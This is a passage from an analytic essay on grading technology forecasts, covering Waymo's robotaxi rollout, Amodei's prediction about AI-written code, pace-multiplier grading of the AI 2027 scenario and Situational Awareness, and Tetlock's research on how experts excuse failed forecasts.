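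In January 2026 Brooks wrote that remote staff were believed to step in every few miles. Data from California's regulator suggest that help is much rarer. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance between July and September 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, which is about one every 200 miles. The figure may leave out advice given to a moving car, but it is hard to say that humans drive a car that needs help so seldom.

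Brooks's extra grade also shares the weakness of Kurzweil's "essentially correct", because Brooks introduced it after he knew the result. However, he later made another of his forecasts easier to fail by agreeing to count services with remote help towards the fifty cities. In 2018 he had meant cars with no help at all.

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some places. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 US cities and lists 15 more as next. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. In October 2026 it opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet, listed by city in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, about twice the total of the estimates Brooks collected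 for August 2025.

San Francisco had a driverless taxi service by 2024, three years after Ford's date and eight years before Brooks's. Waymo had also opened one in some suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, a year before Ford's date. Ford was right that such a service would open but wrong about who would open it, since it never launched one. Brooks was much more accurate than the companies about how fast the taxis would spread. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis is nearly 300 times the estimated Waymo fleet, and Tesla's robotaxis still had a human driver on board or in a chase car when Brooks wrote in mid-2026. Even if Waymo opened in all 15 of its next cities before 2028, it would operate in only 30 cities.

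The verdict on these forecasts has also depended on when they were graded. In January 2024, after the authorities had ordered driverless taxis off the streets, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that sceptics might feel "ultimately validated". That December, General Motors closed Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. A reader who stopped there would have concluded that driverless taxis had failed. Yet in the same year, Waymo proved that Brooks's forecast date of 2032 was too late.

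Self-driving cars also arrived in a different form than people expected. Brooks points out that the original idea was a family car that would take its owner anywhere. Waymo instead runs a taxi fleet inside approved areas, and nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere without anyone paying attention.

The effect on jobs and output is small so far. Uber's customers take more than 30 million trips a day worldwide, so Waymo's rides for all of 2025 equal about half a day of Uber's trips. Running taxis without drivers should make them cheaper, but in California Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million. Some of that loss came from other businesses, and Alphabet does not publish Waymo's share.

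### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected the world to be "there in three to six months", with AI writing "90 percent of the code". That meant between June and September 2025. He was less sure about his next forecast, that AI might be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months, and said "may" where he had earlier said "I think".

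He did not say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which sounds like Anthropic's own experience, but then described a "world" in which AI wrote most code. Most listeners probably thought he meant software in general.

Amodei expected that programmers would still decide what a program was for, settle its overall design, fit it to other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He thought they would become more productive as long as those tasks remained. He also thought AI would eventually take over these "little islands", but gave no date.

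In October 2026 Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). September was 18 months after Amodei made his forecast and a year after the end of his six-month window. The timing ratio for Anthropic's own code, based on the end of that window, is therefore at most 3, since the share may have passed 90% before September. This is within the range of delays that Todd found for company leaders' forecasts.

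The forecast has probably not come true yet for code worldwide. Anthropic makes the tool and its engineers are among the people most likely to use it, so its figure is weak evidence of how much code AI writes at a bank that maintains forty-year-old software. If the worldwide share is still below 90% in December 2026, the ratio will be at least 3.5. It is also unclear whether Anthropic has met the stronger forecast of "essentially all", because "over 90%" could mean 91% or 99%.

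A share can also mislead readers about how much work people still do. Anthropic reported in the same filing that each engineer's daily code contributions in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level. If an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500, of which Claude writes 90%, the engineer writes the other 450, more than four times as many as before. Anthropic's engineers probably write far fewer than that, because the company says they increasingly direct and review the model's work. But a forecast that AI will write 90% of the code could come true without anyone writing less of it. And 45 times as much code isn't necessarily 45 times as much useful software, since a long program can do very little.

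### Late, different or wrong

The table separates the claims that people often grade together. Ratios for events that have not happened are again minimums, as of December 2026.

| Forecast | Date made | Date forecast | Outcome | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI reads images better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021 | Not yet for images in general | 2.0 or more |
| Hinton: no need to train radiologists | 2016 | None given | Has not come | None |
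| Ford: driverless ride-hailing | 2016 | 2021 | Waymo, by 2024 in San Francisco | 1.6 |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Has not come | 7.0 or more |
| Brooks: driverless taxis that go anywhere in their area | 2018 | 2032 or later | By 2024, with remote help | 0.43 or less |
| Amodei: 90% of Anthropic's code | March 2025 | September 2025 | By September 2026 | 3.0 or less |
| Amodei: 90% of all code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Probably has not come | 3.5 or more |

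The time from product to wide use differed greatly among the three cases. At Anthropic it was short because the company could give its own engineers its own tool, needed nobody's permission, and could test the code before relying on it. Waymo has to pay for every car and ask regulators for every new area, and California approved Waymo's latest expansion only in August 2026. In radiology, companies have brought hundreds of products to market, and the main obstacles to replacing doctors are payment rules and liability. These differences may partly explain why forecasts about code came closer than forecasts about cars or hospitals, although three famous cases are too few to establish a pattern.

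The delay between wide use of AI and its effect on jobs is the hardest to grade, because a missing effect has two possible explanations. Radiologists may keep their jobs for another ten years and then lose them, in which case anyone who predicted job losses in 2016 was much too early. Or software that reads scans may never reduce the number of radiologists, in which case the prediction was wrong about the mechanism and would have failed whatever date it gave.

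Forecasters currently seem more likely to have been wrong about the mechanism than only about the timing. If automating a task removed jobs in proportion, hospitals that use a lot of AI should have cut radiologists by now, but the Mayo Clinic has hired many more. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies doctors' labour markets, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that spreadsheets had a similar effect on accountants, who gave up routine calculation and moved into advisory work. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) argues more generally that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs.

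A serious objection to this reading is that employment could hold steady or grow while AI takes over nine tasks out of ten, and then fall quickly after the tenth. This could happen if a job survives until AI can do all of its tasks, as Herpfer also thinks and Amodei's "little islands" assume. Ten years of rising employment would then be very weak evidence about the eleventh year. The payment rules make this harder to judge, because they would keep radiologists employed even if software could do everything. Demand for scans has also risen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population, so without AI the shortage of radiologists might have been worse.

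Amodei's forecast about jobs may be a better test because it has a date. He warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, though he has more recently said that it may transform and expand some kinds of work. Hinton's advice about radiologists had no date, so nobody can prove that it was wrong rather than late. A grader who calls it late should be able to point to some sign that hospitals are starting to need fewer radiologists, but after ten years the signs suggest they need more.

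## Can a forecast be graded by how fast events are following it?

A grader can assess a forecast that gives figures for many dates much earlier than one that gives a single date, by checking how far events have moved along the predicted path. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has graded its scenario *AI 2027* this way since February 2026. The method works reasonably well for quantities that grow steadily, such as revenue, but it gives only weak evidence about the scenario's ending, which depends on events that have not started yet.

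### From a dated path to a multiplier

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its programming and then its research during 2027. By the end of that year the AI is superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost everything. They published the scenario on 3 April 2025, after about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they gave figures for measures such as test scores, company revenue and computing power.

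Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, did the first grading. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. Write a detailed, dated path.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the path or heading somewhere else.
4. If they are following it, estimate how fast, and move the remaining dates to match.

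The last step is to estimate the pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario described. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

One of the scenario's figures was a company valuation of $500 billion, which an AI company reaches in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and reached $500 billion in October 2025. Counting from April, the scenario allowed two months and reality took six:

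pace multiplier = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it took = 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33

The multiplier is the inverse of the timing ratio, so a ratio of 6/2, or 3, gives a multiplier of about 0.33. The result depends on the exact dates. If "June" means the end of June, the scenario allowed nearly three months and the multiplier is close to 0.5. Lifland and Kokotajlo's figure of 44% lies between these two values.

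A grader can also calculate a multiplier before events reach the forecast level or the deadline passes. If revenue nine months after publication is at the level the scenario gave for month six, the multiplier is 6/9, or 0.67.

### Turning a gap in level into a gap in time

Many of the scenario's figures are levels on a given date, so a grader has to turn "too high by this much" into "too early by this long". On an exponential trend, where a quantity multiplies by the same factor each year, the conversion is:

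years behind = ln(forecast level ÷ actual level) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln of the growth factor is the trend's growth rate. Suppose a forecaster expects a level of 100 in January, the actual level is 50, and the quantity quadruples every year. Then ln(2) ÷ ln(4) is 0.5, so reality is six months behind the forecast. By the same formula, Kurzweil's supercomputer could be eight times too slow and only about three years late.

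The steeper the trend, the less time it takes to close a given gap between a forecast and the actual level. METR once estimated that the time horizon of AI systems doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the recent rate at about ten times a year. If a system can complete tasks only half as long as forecast, it is seven months behind on the old trend and less than four months behind on the new one.

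A forecast of fast-growing revenue can be far off on the amount but much closer on the timing. In the scenario, the leading company's annualised revenue roughly triples in a year, from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion at the end of 2026. Anthropic's revenue of about $65 billion in September 2026 was 71% above the scenario's $38 billion, but at that growth rate it was only about six months ahead. Counting from April 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered 23 months of the scenario's path in 17 months, about 1.3 times the forecast pace.

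The conversion to a delay fails for anything that doesn't grow exponentially. Test scores can't pass 100%, and valuations jump when a company sells shares, then stay the same for months. The conversion also assumes that reality is on the same trend as the forecast, at a different point. If real growth is slower, the gap in time keeps widening, and any single figure for the delay is soon out of date.

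### Was the scenario running at 65% or 84%?

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress was going at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The individual results varied widely. The table gives the main ones, including two from the comments on a critical post by Second Thoughts, a blog about AI.

| Measure | Scenario | Reality | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | Rises from 72% to 85% | 74.5% | About 0.2, if the path is a straight line |
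| METR time horizon, against a typical path from the forecasters' model | | | 1.04 |
| METR time horizon, against the path they first published | | | 0.66 |
| Leading company's revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI | | | 0.17 |

The two figures for METR's time horizon come from the same data. The graph that the forecasters originally shared contained an error, so its curve did not match their model's predictions. Progress was on schedule compared with the curve they meant to draw, but a third slower than the curve they published. A grader who holds forecasters to what they published should use the second figure.

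The 65% also depends on how much weight each prediction gets. Counting the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected those figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They took an average for each category first and then combined the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%.

The overall figure depends on whether predictions or categories are counted equally. Suppose all seven computing predictions are exactly on schedule, and the other eight, spread over four categories, are running at half speed. Counting every prediction equally gives (7 + 4) ÷ 15, or 73%. Counting the five categories equally gives (1 + 2) ÷ 5, or 60%. If the forecaster had added three more predictions about data centres, also on schedule, the first figure would have risen but not the second.

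Lifland and Kokotajlo have a good reason for their choice of weights. They say most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and they can measure those capabilities directly. But they chose the weights after the results were in, and the choice moves the forecast by up to about a year. In the scenario, the rise from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by 0.65 gives the range they report, late 2027 to mid-2029. Dividing by 0.84 would have given May 2027 to July 2028.

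They then adjusted the dates again, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

Second Thoughts objected to the weighting from the other side, arguing that the most important part of the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, where the multiplier was only 0.17. Kokotajlo replied that his team had overestimated the speed-up at the start, in April 2025, and that the line since then had been lower than they expected but with a similar slope. This is a fair reply, because a multiplier combines errors in the starting point with errors in the rate. A driver who starts 50 kilometres further back than forecast but drives at the forecast speed will look slow at every checkpoint, and slowest at the first.

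### The summer revision

By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had more data and added a note to their February article raising their estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%. The full regrading in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined, and used 75% for its calculations. Todd's audit gives the same range.

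Reality fell further behind the scenario even as its average pace rose from 65% to 75% of the scenario's. After nine months at 65%, it was about three months behind, and after 16 months at 75%, it was four months behind. Even a constant delay produces a rising percentage, because the delay becomes a smaller share of the time elapsed. The pace over the seven months in between was about 88%, so progress in 2026 had come much closer to the scenario's speed but was still slower.

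Even that comparison is rough, because the list of predictions had changed. Lifland and colleagues dropped the test scores for mid-2025, one of which was among the slowest results, and the computing figures for late 2025, which were mostly on schedule. They kept a survey measure of public worry about AI, which was their largest error. Kokotajlo later wondered in the comments whether it belonged on the list, since AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it. Leaving it out would have given a higher multiplier and earlier dates.

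Some of the scenario's misses do not belong in the multiplier. In its section on mid-2026, the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects and gives them priority for computing power. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that this had not happened. It might happen in 2028, or never, so averaging it in as a pace of zero would treat a possible error about whether it will happen as an error about when. They were about right that the best Chinese models would be some six months behind the American ones.

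They calculated that a steady pace of 75% would bring an "automated coder" in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% in early 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. But the three forecasters gave this calculation little weight. Lifland and colleagues gave medians for the automated coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), a spread of more than two years even though all three had seen the same grading. Kokotajlo said that the 75% figure had moved his forecast by one month.

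### Five months ahead

On 10 November 2026 the group published a very different result in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which relied on a METR investigation of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. If progress was 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as before.

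The scenario reaches that speed around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. On this measure, reality is five months ahead of the scenario. It has covered 24 months of the path in 19, so events are moving about 1.26 times as fast as forecast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's own model. All the forecasters who signed the post now think a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027.

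The five-month lead rests on several uncertain steps. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end the lead could disappear. The 80% is a guess, and Anthropic had METR remove much of the evidence behind it from the public report, saying the details could help other developers speed up their research. 凤凰网 reports that readers can check the estimate of 1.9 times against a published curve but have much less to go on for the other two figures. The April 2027 date comes from a model that roughly reproduces the scenario's trend, so nobody published that date in 2025.

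Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions the 80% for another reason. METR found that faster growth in the computing power used to train models explained little of the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments probably explains some of it. If so, AI's share of the acceleration is smaller and the lead is shorter.

In February the speed-up of AI research was one of the scenario's slowest measures. In November a closely related measure was ahead of schedule. The first measure covers only software research and the second covers all progress in AI models, but a change that large suggests that one of the two figures was a poor estimate or that the speed-up can change very quickly.

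### Why other graders disagree

The forecasters graded themselves, but they published a spreadsheet of their predictions and verdicts and judged themselves harshly in places. Other people's conclusions about how events compare with the scenario range from a delay of a few weeks to a gap that widens every month.

The most favourable assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025), looked at the scenario's predicted scores for August 2025 of 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld. By the end of September, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% and about 62%, and the writer concluded that the predictions were late "by weeks, not months".

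A commenter replied that a month is a lot when the forecast covers only four or five. The scenario required a gain of 15 points on SWE-bench Verified in five months, and the actual gain was 12 in six, so progress was a third slower. The commenter also estimated that progress on OSWorld was about 46% slower, arguing that the post had used scores from a corrected version of the test, but partly withdrew the estimate after the writer showed that some systems did worse on the new version. The two agreed on most of the scores but disagreed about whether to describe the error in weeks or as a proportion. The proportion matters more for the rest of the scenario. If everything takes a third longer, events that the scenario puts in January 2027 move to August 2027.

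They also used different scores from Lifland and Kokotajlo, who credited the best model of mid-2025 with 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified. The post counted the higher scores that models get by making many attempts in parallel.

At the other extreme, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares the scenario with figures that OpenAI and Google released on the research tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's path had AI completing tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI measured and 114 times as long as Google measured. On a trend that grows tenfold a year, a 111-fold error is a delay of about two years. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world figure was growing much more slowly than the scenario's path, so the gap was widening and can't be described as a fixed delay.

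Naam and the AI Futures Project are measuring different things. METR's time horizon is based on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and by that measure Lifland and Kokotajlo found the scenario on schedule. Work inside companies is messier, and the scenario needs AI to automate messy research, so Naam's figures may be more relevant. But he had little data from Anthropic, whose models METR had found to be accelerating.

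### A path that was never the median

A multiplier below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasters expected events too soon. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, and suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

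If Kokotajlo's median was right, an event that the scenario puts in January 2027 should happen in about January 2028. That is 33 months after publication instead of 21, or 0.64 times the scenario's pace. The pace measured in February 2026 was almost exactly that, so the grading was a good result for Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, even though it looked like a failure for the scenario.

A forecast built from the most likely time for each step usually puts the outcome too early, as a commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out. This is because a step can overrun by years, but it can't save more time than it was expected to take. Suppose a project has three independent steps, and each has a 40% chance of taking four months, a 30% chance of taking eight and a 30% chance of taking sixteen. A forecast that uses the most likely time for each step has the project finishing in twelve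 months. The chance that all three steps go that fast is only 6.4%, and the average total is more than 26 months.

Lifland answered that the team had tried to keep the whole story plausible, not just choose the most likely next event each time. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he added that people find a scenario more real than an abstract argument and are more likely to read it to the end. The scenario format makes the forecast harder to grade, because a reader who remembers only the title will think the forecast was 2027. The team could have avoided some of the confusion by publishing a second path for their median, so that graders could measure events against both.

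### Will the pace last?

Multiplying the remaining dates by a constant assumes that events will keep following the forecast at the same rate as they have so far. That assumption fits *AI 2027* poorly, because the scenario consists mostly of ordinary progress for its first 20 months and mostly of explosive progress after that.

Second Thoughts pointed out that people who expect an explosion and people who expect gradual change make similar predictions until AI is very capable. A good grade for 2025 is therefore little evidence for one group over the other. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* similarly objected that even a hardened sceptic would probably not have been much further off about mid-2025 than AI 2027 was. Lifland disagreed with Second Thoughts, and thinks people who look carefully will find evidence before then.

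The acceleration METR found is evidence of this kind, but it covers only part of the path. Tadepalli notes that METR studied AI's effect on AI research, while people who doubt a fast takeoff mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that beats experts at everything. They think that step may depend on things like collecting data in other fields, so a multiplier of 1.26 for AI research doesn't help resolve the disagreement.

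Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can also move the dates a great deal, as Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely. Cotra (2026) observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year.

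Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder shows how unstable such forecasts are. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August his median was November 2027. A pace multiplier measured at any of those times would have been a weak basis for a decision that depended on the date.

### Grading *Situational Awareness*

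In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". The essay has far fewer dated figures than *AI 2027*, and graders have mostly judged it claim by claim.

Where Aschenbrenner's essay has a trend, a gap between a model and that trend can still be converted into time. He expected computing power and better algorithms each to contribute about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about 3.2), or tenfold together. Nathan Delisle's June 2025 audit found this pace roughly supported, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line, which is equivalent to six months ahead or behind.

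Revenue looked worse when Jamie Harris evaluated the essay in March 2026. Aschenbrenner had sketched annualised AI revenue of about $100 billion, and the highest count Harris found was about $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion by July, so on that count the shortfall lasted only a few months.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that open models, which anyone can download, would fade as American companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were about three to six months behind the leading companies' models. A pace multiplier cannot express this error, because the gap did not open up in the way he described, even slowly. Much of his argument for guarding the companies' secrets depended on that gap. His defenders correctly reply that the very best models are still closed, but that is a much weaker claim than his policy advice required.

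## Is "I was only off on the timing" a good defence?

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that his forecast about radiologists had been wrong on timing but not direction, and Ray Kurzweil and Herbert Simon defended late forecasts similarly. The defence can be sound, because an event that comes late can still be evidence for the theory behind a forecast if rival theories made the event seem even less likely. But forecasters seldom check what their rivals expected. Philip Tetlock, who collected political experts' predictions for almost twenty years, found that the experts readily made such excuses for themselves but almost never for anyone else.

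### What experts said when they were wrong

In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled watching political advisers explain away their mistakes in the 1980s. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Neither side learned much from Gorbachev's rise or the Soviet collapse. Tetlock used an existing term for this, "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", which means that people keep the same beliefs whatever happens.

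Tetlock reported his main study in the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, not the Stuart Armstrong who organised the grading of Kurzweil.) Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that most of the experts had a doctorate and that they averaged 12 years of experience. For a typical question, they divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. They barely beat a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple rules that extend the recent past.

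Tetlock sorted the experts by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and tolerate uncertainty. Foxes forecast better over both short and long periods, but they too did worse than the simple rules.

When a forecast failed, the experts had seven kinds of defence, which LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, lists in a chapter-by-chapter review of the book:

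1. The test was unfair, for example because the conditions attached to the forecast never came about.
2. An unlikely shock from outside changed the outcome.
3. The event almost happened.
4. The forecast was right but at the wrong time.
5. Nobody can predict politics.
6. It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse.
7. It was bad luck.

Hedgehogs relied on these defences more than foxes did. Tetlock described their version of the timing defence in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*: "what I predicted didn't happen, but it will happen soon". He added that hedgehogs usually belong to political or theoretical movements, whose members help them find excuses.

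Any of the seven defences can be true. One of Tetlock's questions was whether Canada would break up, and in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by just over one percentage point. An expert who had predicted a break-up could fairly say it almost happened. Conditional forecasts, such as "if the government adopts this policy, expect that result", make such defences even easier. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner point out that governments seldom adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind. If the result doesn't follow, the forecaster can always say the condition was never met.

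### How far did they change their minds?

For some questions, Tetlock had the experts commit themselves in advance. They said how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the amount by which their confidence should change:

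odds after = odds before × (probability of outcome if own view is right ÷ probability of outcome if rival view is right)

Suppose an expert is 75% confident in her own view, which is odds of 3 to 1. She thinks an outcome is 20% likely if she is right and 60% likely if her rival is right, and it happens. Her odds should fall to 3 × (20 ÷ 60), or 1 to 1, so her confidence should drop to 50%.

LeCompte reports that after being wrong, hedgehogs moved only 19% of the distance the theorem required and foxes 59%. In this example, a typical hedgehog would stop at about 70% and a typical fox at about 60%. Hedgehogs sometimes became more confident after being wrong. After being right, hedgehogs moved 80% of the required distance and foxes 60%.

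Foxes were therefore slow to learn, but about equally slow whether the news was good or bad. Hedgehogs responded about four times as strongly to good news as to bad news. That difference adds up over a long record. Suppose the same expert next sees an outcome that is twice as likely on her own view as on her rival's. After one failure and one success, her confidence should have fallen from 75% to 67%. A fox would end at 69%, but a hedgehog would end at 80%.

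The defences probably account for some of this, since an expert who believes that a forecast nearly came true has little reason to change her mind. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), a chapter by Tetlock, separates the question of how well the defences protect an expert's confidence from the question of whether they are rational. A defence can protect confidence very well and still be a bad argument.

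Tetlock's clearest evidence of bad argument is that experts applied the defences unevenly. His 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, reports that experts, especially those who liked simple explanations and firm conclusions, tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way when it threatened their account of the past, but welcomed it when it rescued one of their forecasts. Collins adds that experts often asked not to have a near miss held against them, but almost none asked for the same treatment for rivals.

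An even-handed expert would have to apply the same standard to every forecast, even when that means losing credit. If someone who predicted Quebec's independence gets partial credit because it nearly happened, then someone who predicted a united Canada was nearly wrong and should lose some credit. Similarly, a forecaster who wants to be excused when an event comes ten years late should excuse a rival who expected it ten years later than it came. Someone who excuses Simon's forecast about computer chess should also excuse the researchers who in 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2054, when it took less than two years.

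### Would partial credit have closed the gap?

Tetlock changed his scoring to address the hedgehogs' complaints. He adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, gave extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, and gave partial credit for wrong forecasts that the experts claimed as near misses. According to LeCompte, the credit for near misses helped hedgehogs catch up because they had more misses to claim, but only implausibly large adjustments eliminated the gap.

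Invented numbers show why the adjustment has to be so large. Say that a fox is right on 60 of 100 forecasts and a hedgehog on 50. The hedgehog claims 30 near misses and the fox 20. Half credit for each gives the hedgehog 65 points and the fox 70. The two draw level, at 80 points each, only if every near miss counts as a complete success, and by then the scorer has stopped distinguishing between what happened and what the forecasters say nearly happened. (Tetlock scored probabilities, so his sums were less simple.)

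The choice of which near misses to count can also determine whether one group of forecasters beats another. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons. Rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 increased the specialists' lead, and rescoring them as if there had been a nuclear war removed it.

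Tschoegl and Armstrong give a more sympathetic account of why hedgehogs make excuses. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, and his clients read several forecasters to learn the range of plausible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He suggests consulting four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog. A hedgehog who moves towards the consensus becomes useless for this purpose, and clients ignore the forecast of one who doubts it in public. Hedgehogs therefore have to stay confident despite often being wrong, and excuses help them do so. Their usefulness is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't make their excuses true.

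### Three forecasters of computer chess

Tetlock showed that experts overuse the timing defence, but that doesn't settle when it is sound. To test it, a grader needs to know what the forecaster and the rivals expected for every period, including the one in which the event happened. Suppose three people in late 1957 each gave numbers, period by period, for when a computer would beat the world chess champion. None of them represents Simon, who gave only a limit of ten years.

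| Forecaster | First decade (to 1967) | Second (to 1977) | Third (to 1987) | Fourth (to 1997) | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 20% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 96% |
| Uncertain | 10% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 45% |

Deep Blue's victory in 1997 fell in the fourth decade. The optimist had given that decade 3% and the sceptic 1%, so the result favours the optimist over the sceptic by 3 to 1. This is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence on one view divided by its probability on another, and it is the bracketed term in Bayes' theorem. The uncertain forecaster had given the decade 15%, so the result favours that forecaster over the optimist by 5 to 1.

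So the optimist can claim some support from Deep Blue, but only against the sceptic. If a reader in 1957 had thought the three forecasters equally likely to be right, the result would raise the uncertain forecaster's share from 33% to 79%. The optimist's share would halve to 16%, and the sceptic's would fall to 5%.

"I was only off on the timing" avoids this result by changing the question to whether a computer would win by 1997. The optimist had put that at 98%, the uncertain forecaster at 55% and the sceptic at 4%, so the optimist comes first. But the reader knows which decade the win came in, and the only reason to ignore that is that it makes the optimist look worse.

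The optimist's lead over the sceptic is also fragile. A milder sceptic who gave each decade 4%, and the remaining 84% to later or never, would beat the optimist by 4 to 3. If the optimist had given the fourth decade no probability at all, Deep Blue's win would have completely refuted his forecast, even though he had the direction right. Whether he deserves any credit depends on how much probability he left for being badly late. A forecaster who names a single date doesn't provide that information.

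### Waiting for the event

People often use the timing defence before the event has happened, when it amounts to a new forecast. In 1967 no computer was close to beating the champion. The optimist could still say, consistently with his own numbers, that he expected a win soon. He had 30% of his probability left, and 20 points of that were for the next decade, so the chance of a win in that decade was two in three.

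That reply assumes the optimist's view is right. He had put the probability of no champion by 1967 at 30%, while the uncertain forecaster had put it at 90% and the sceptic at 99%. A reader who began by trusting all three equally should by 1967 have trusted the optimist least, and put the chance of a win in the next decade at about 16%, not 67%. LeCompte says this mistake was common in Tetlock's study, where experts usually set their probabilities as though their own view was certain to be right.

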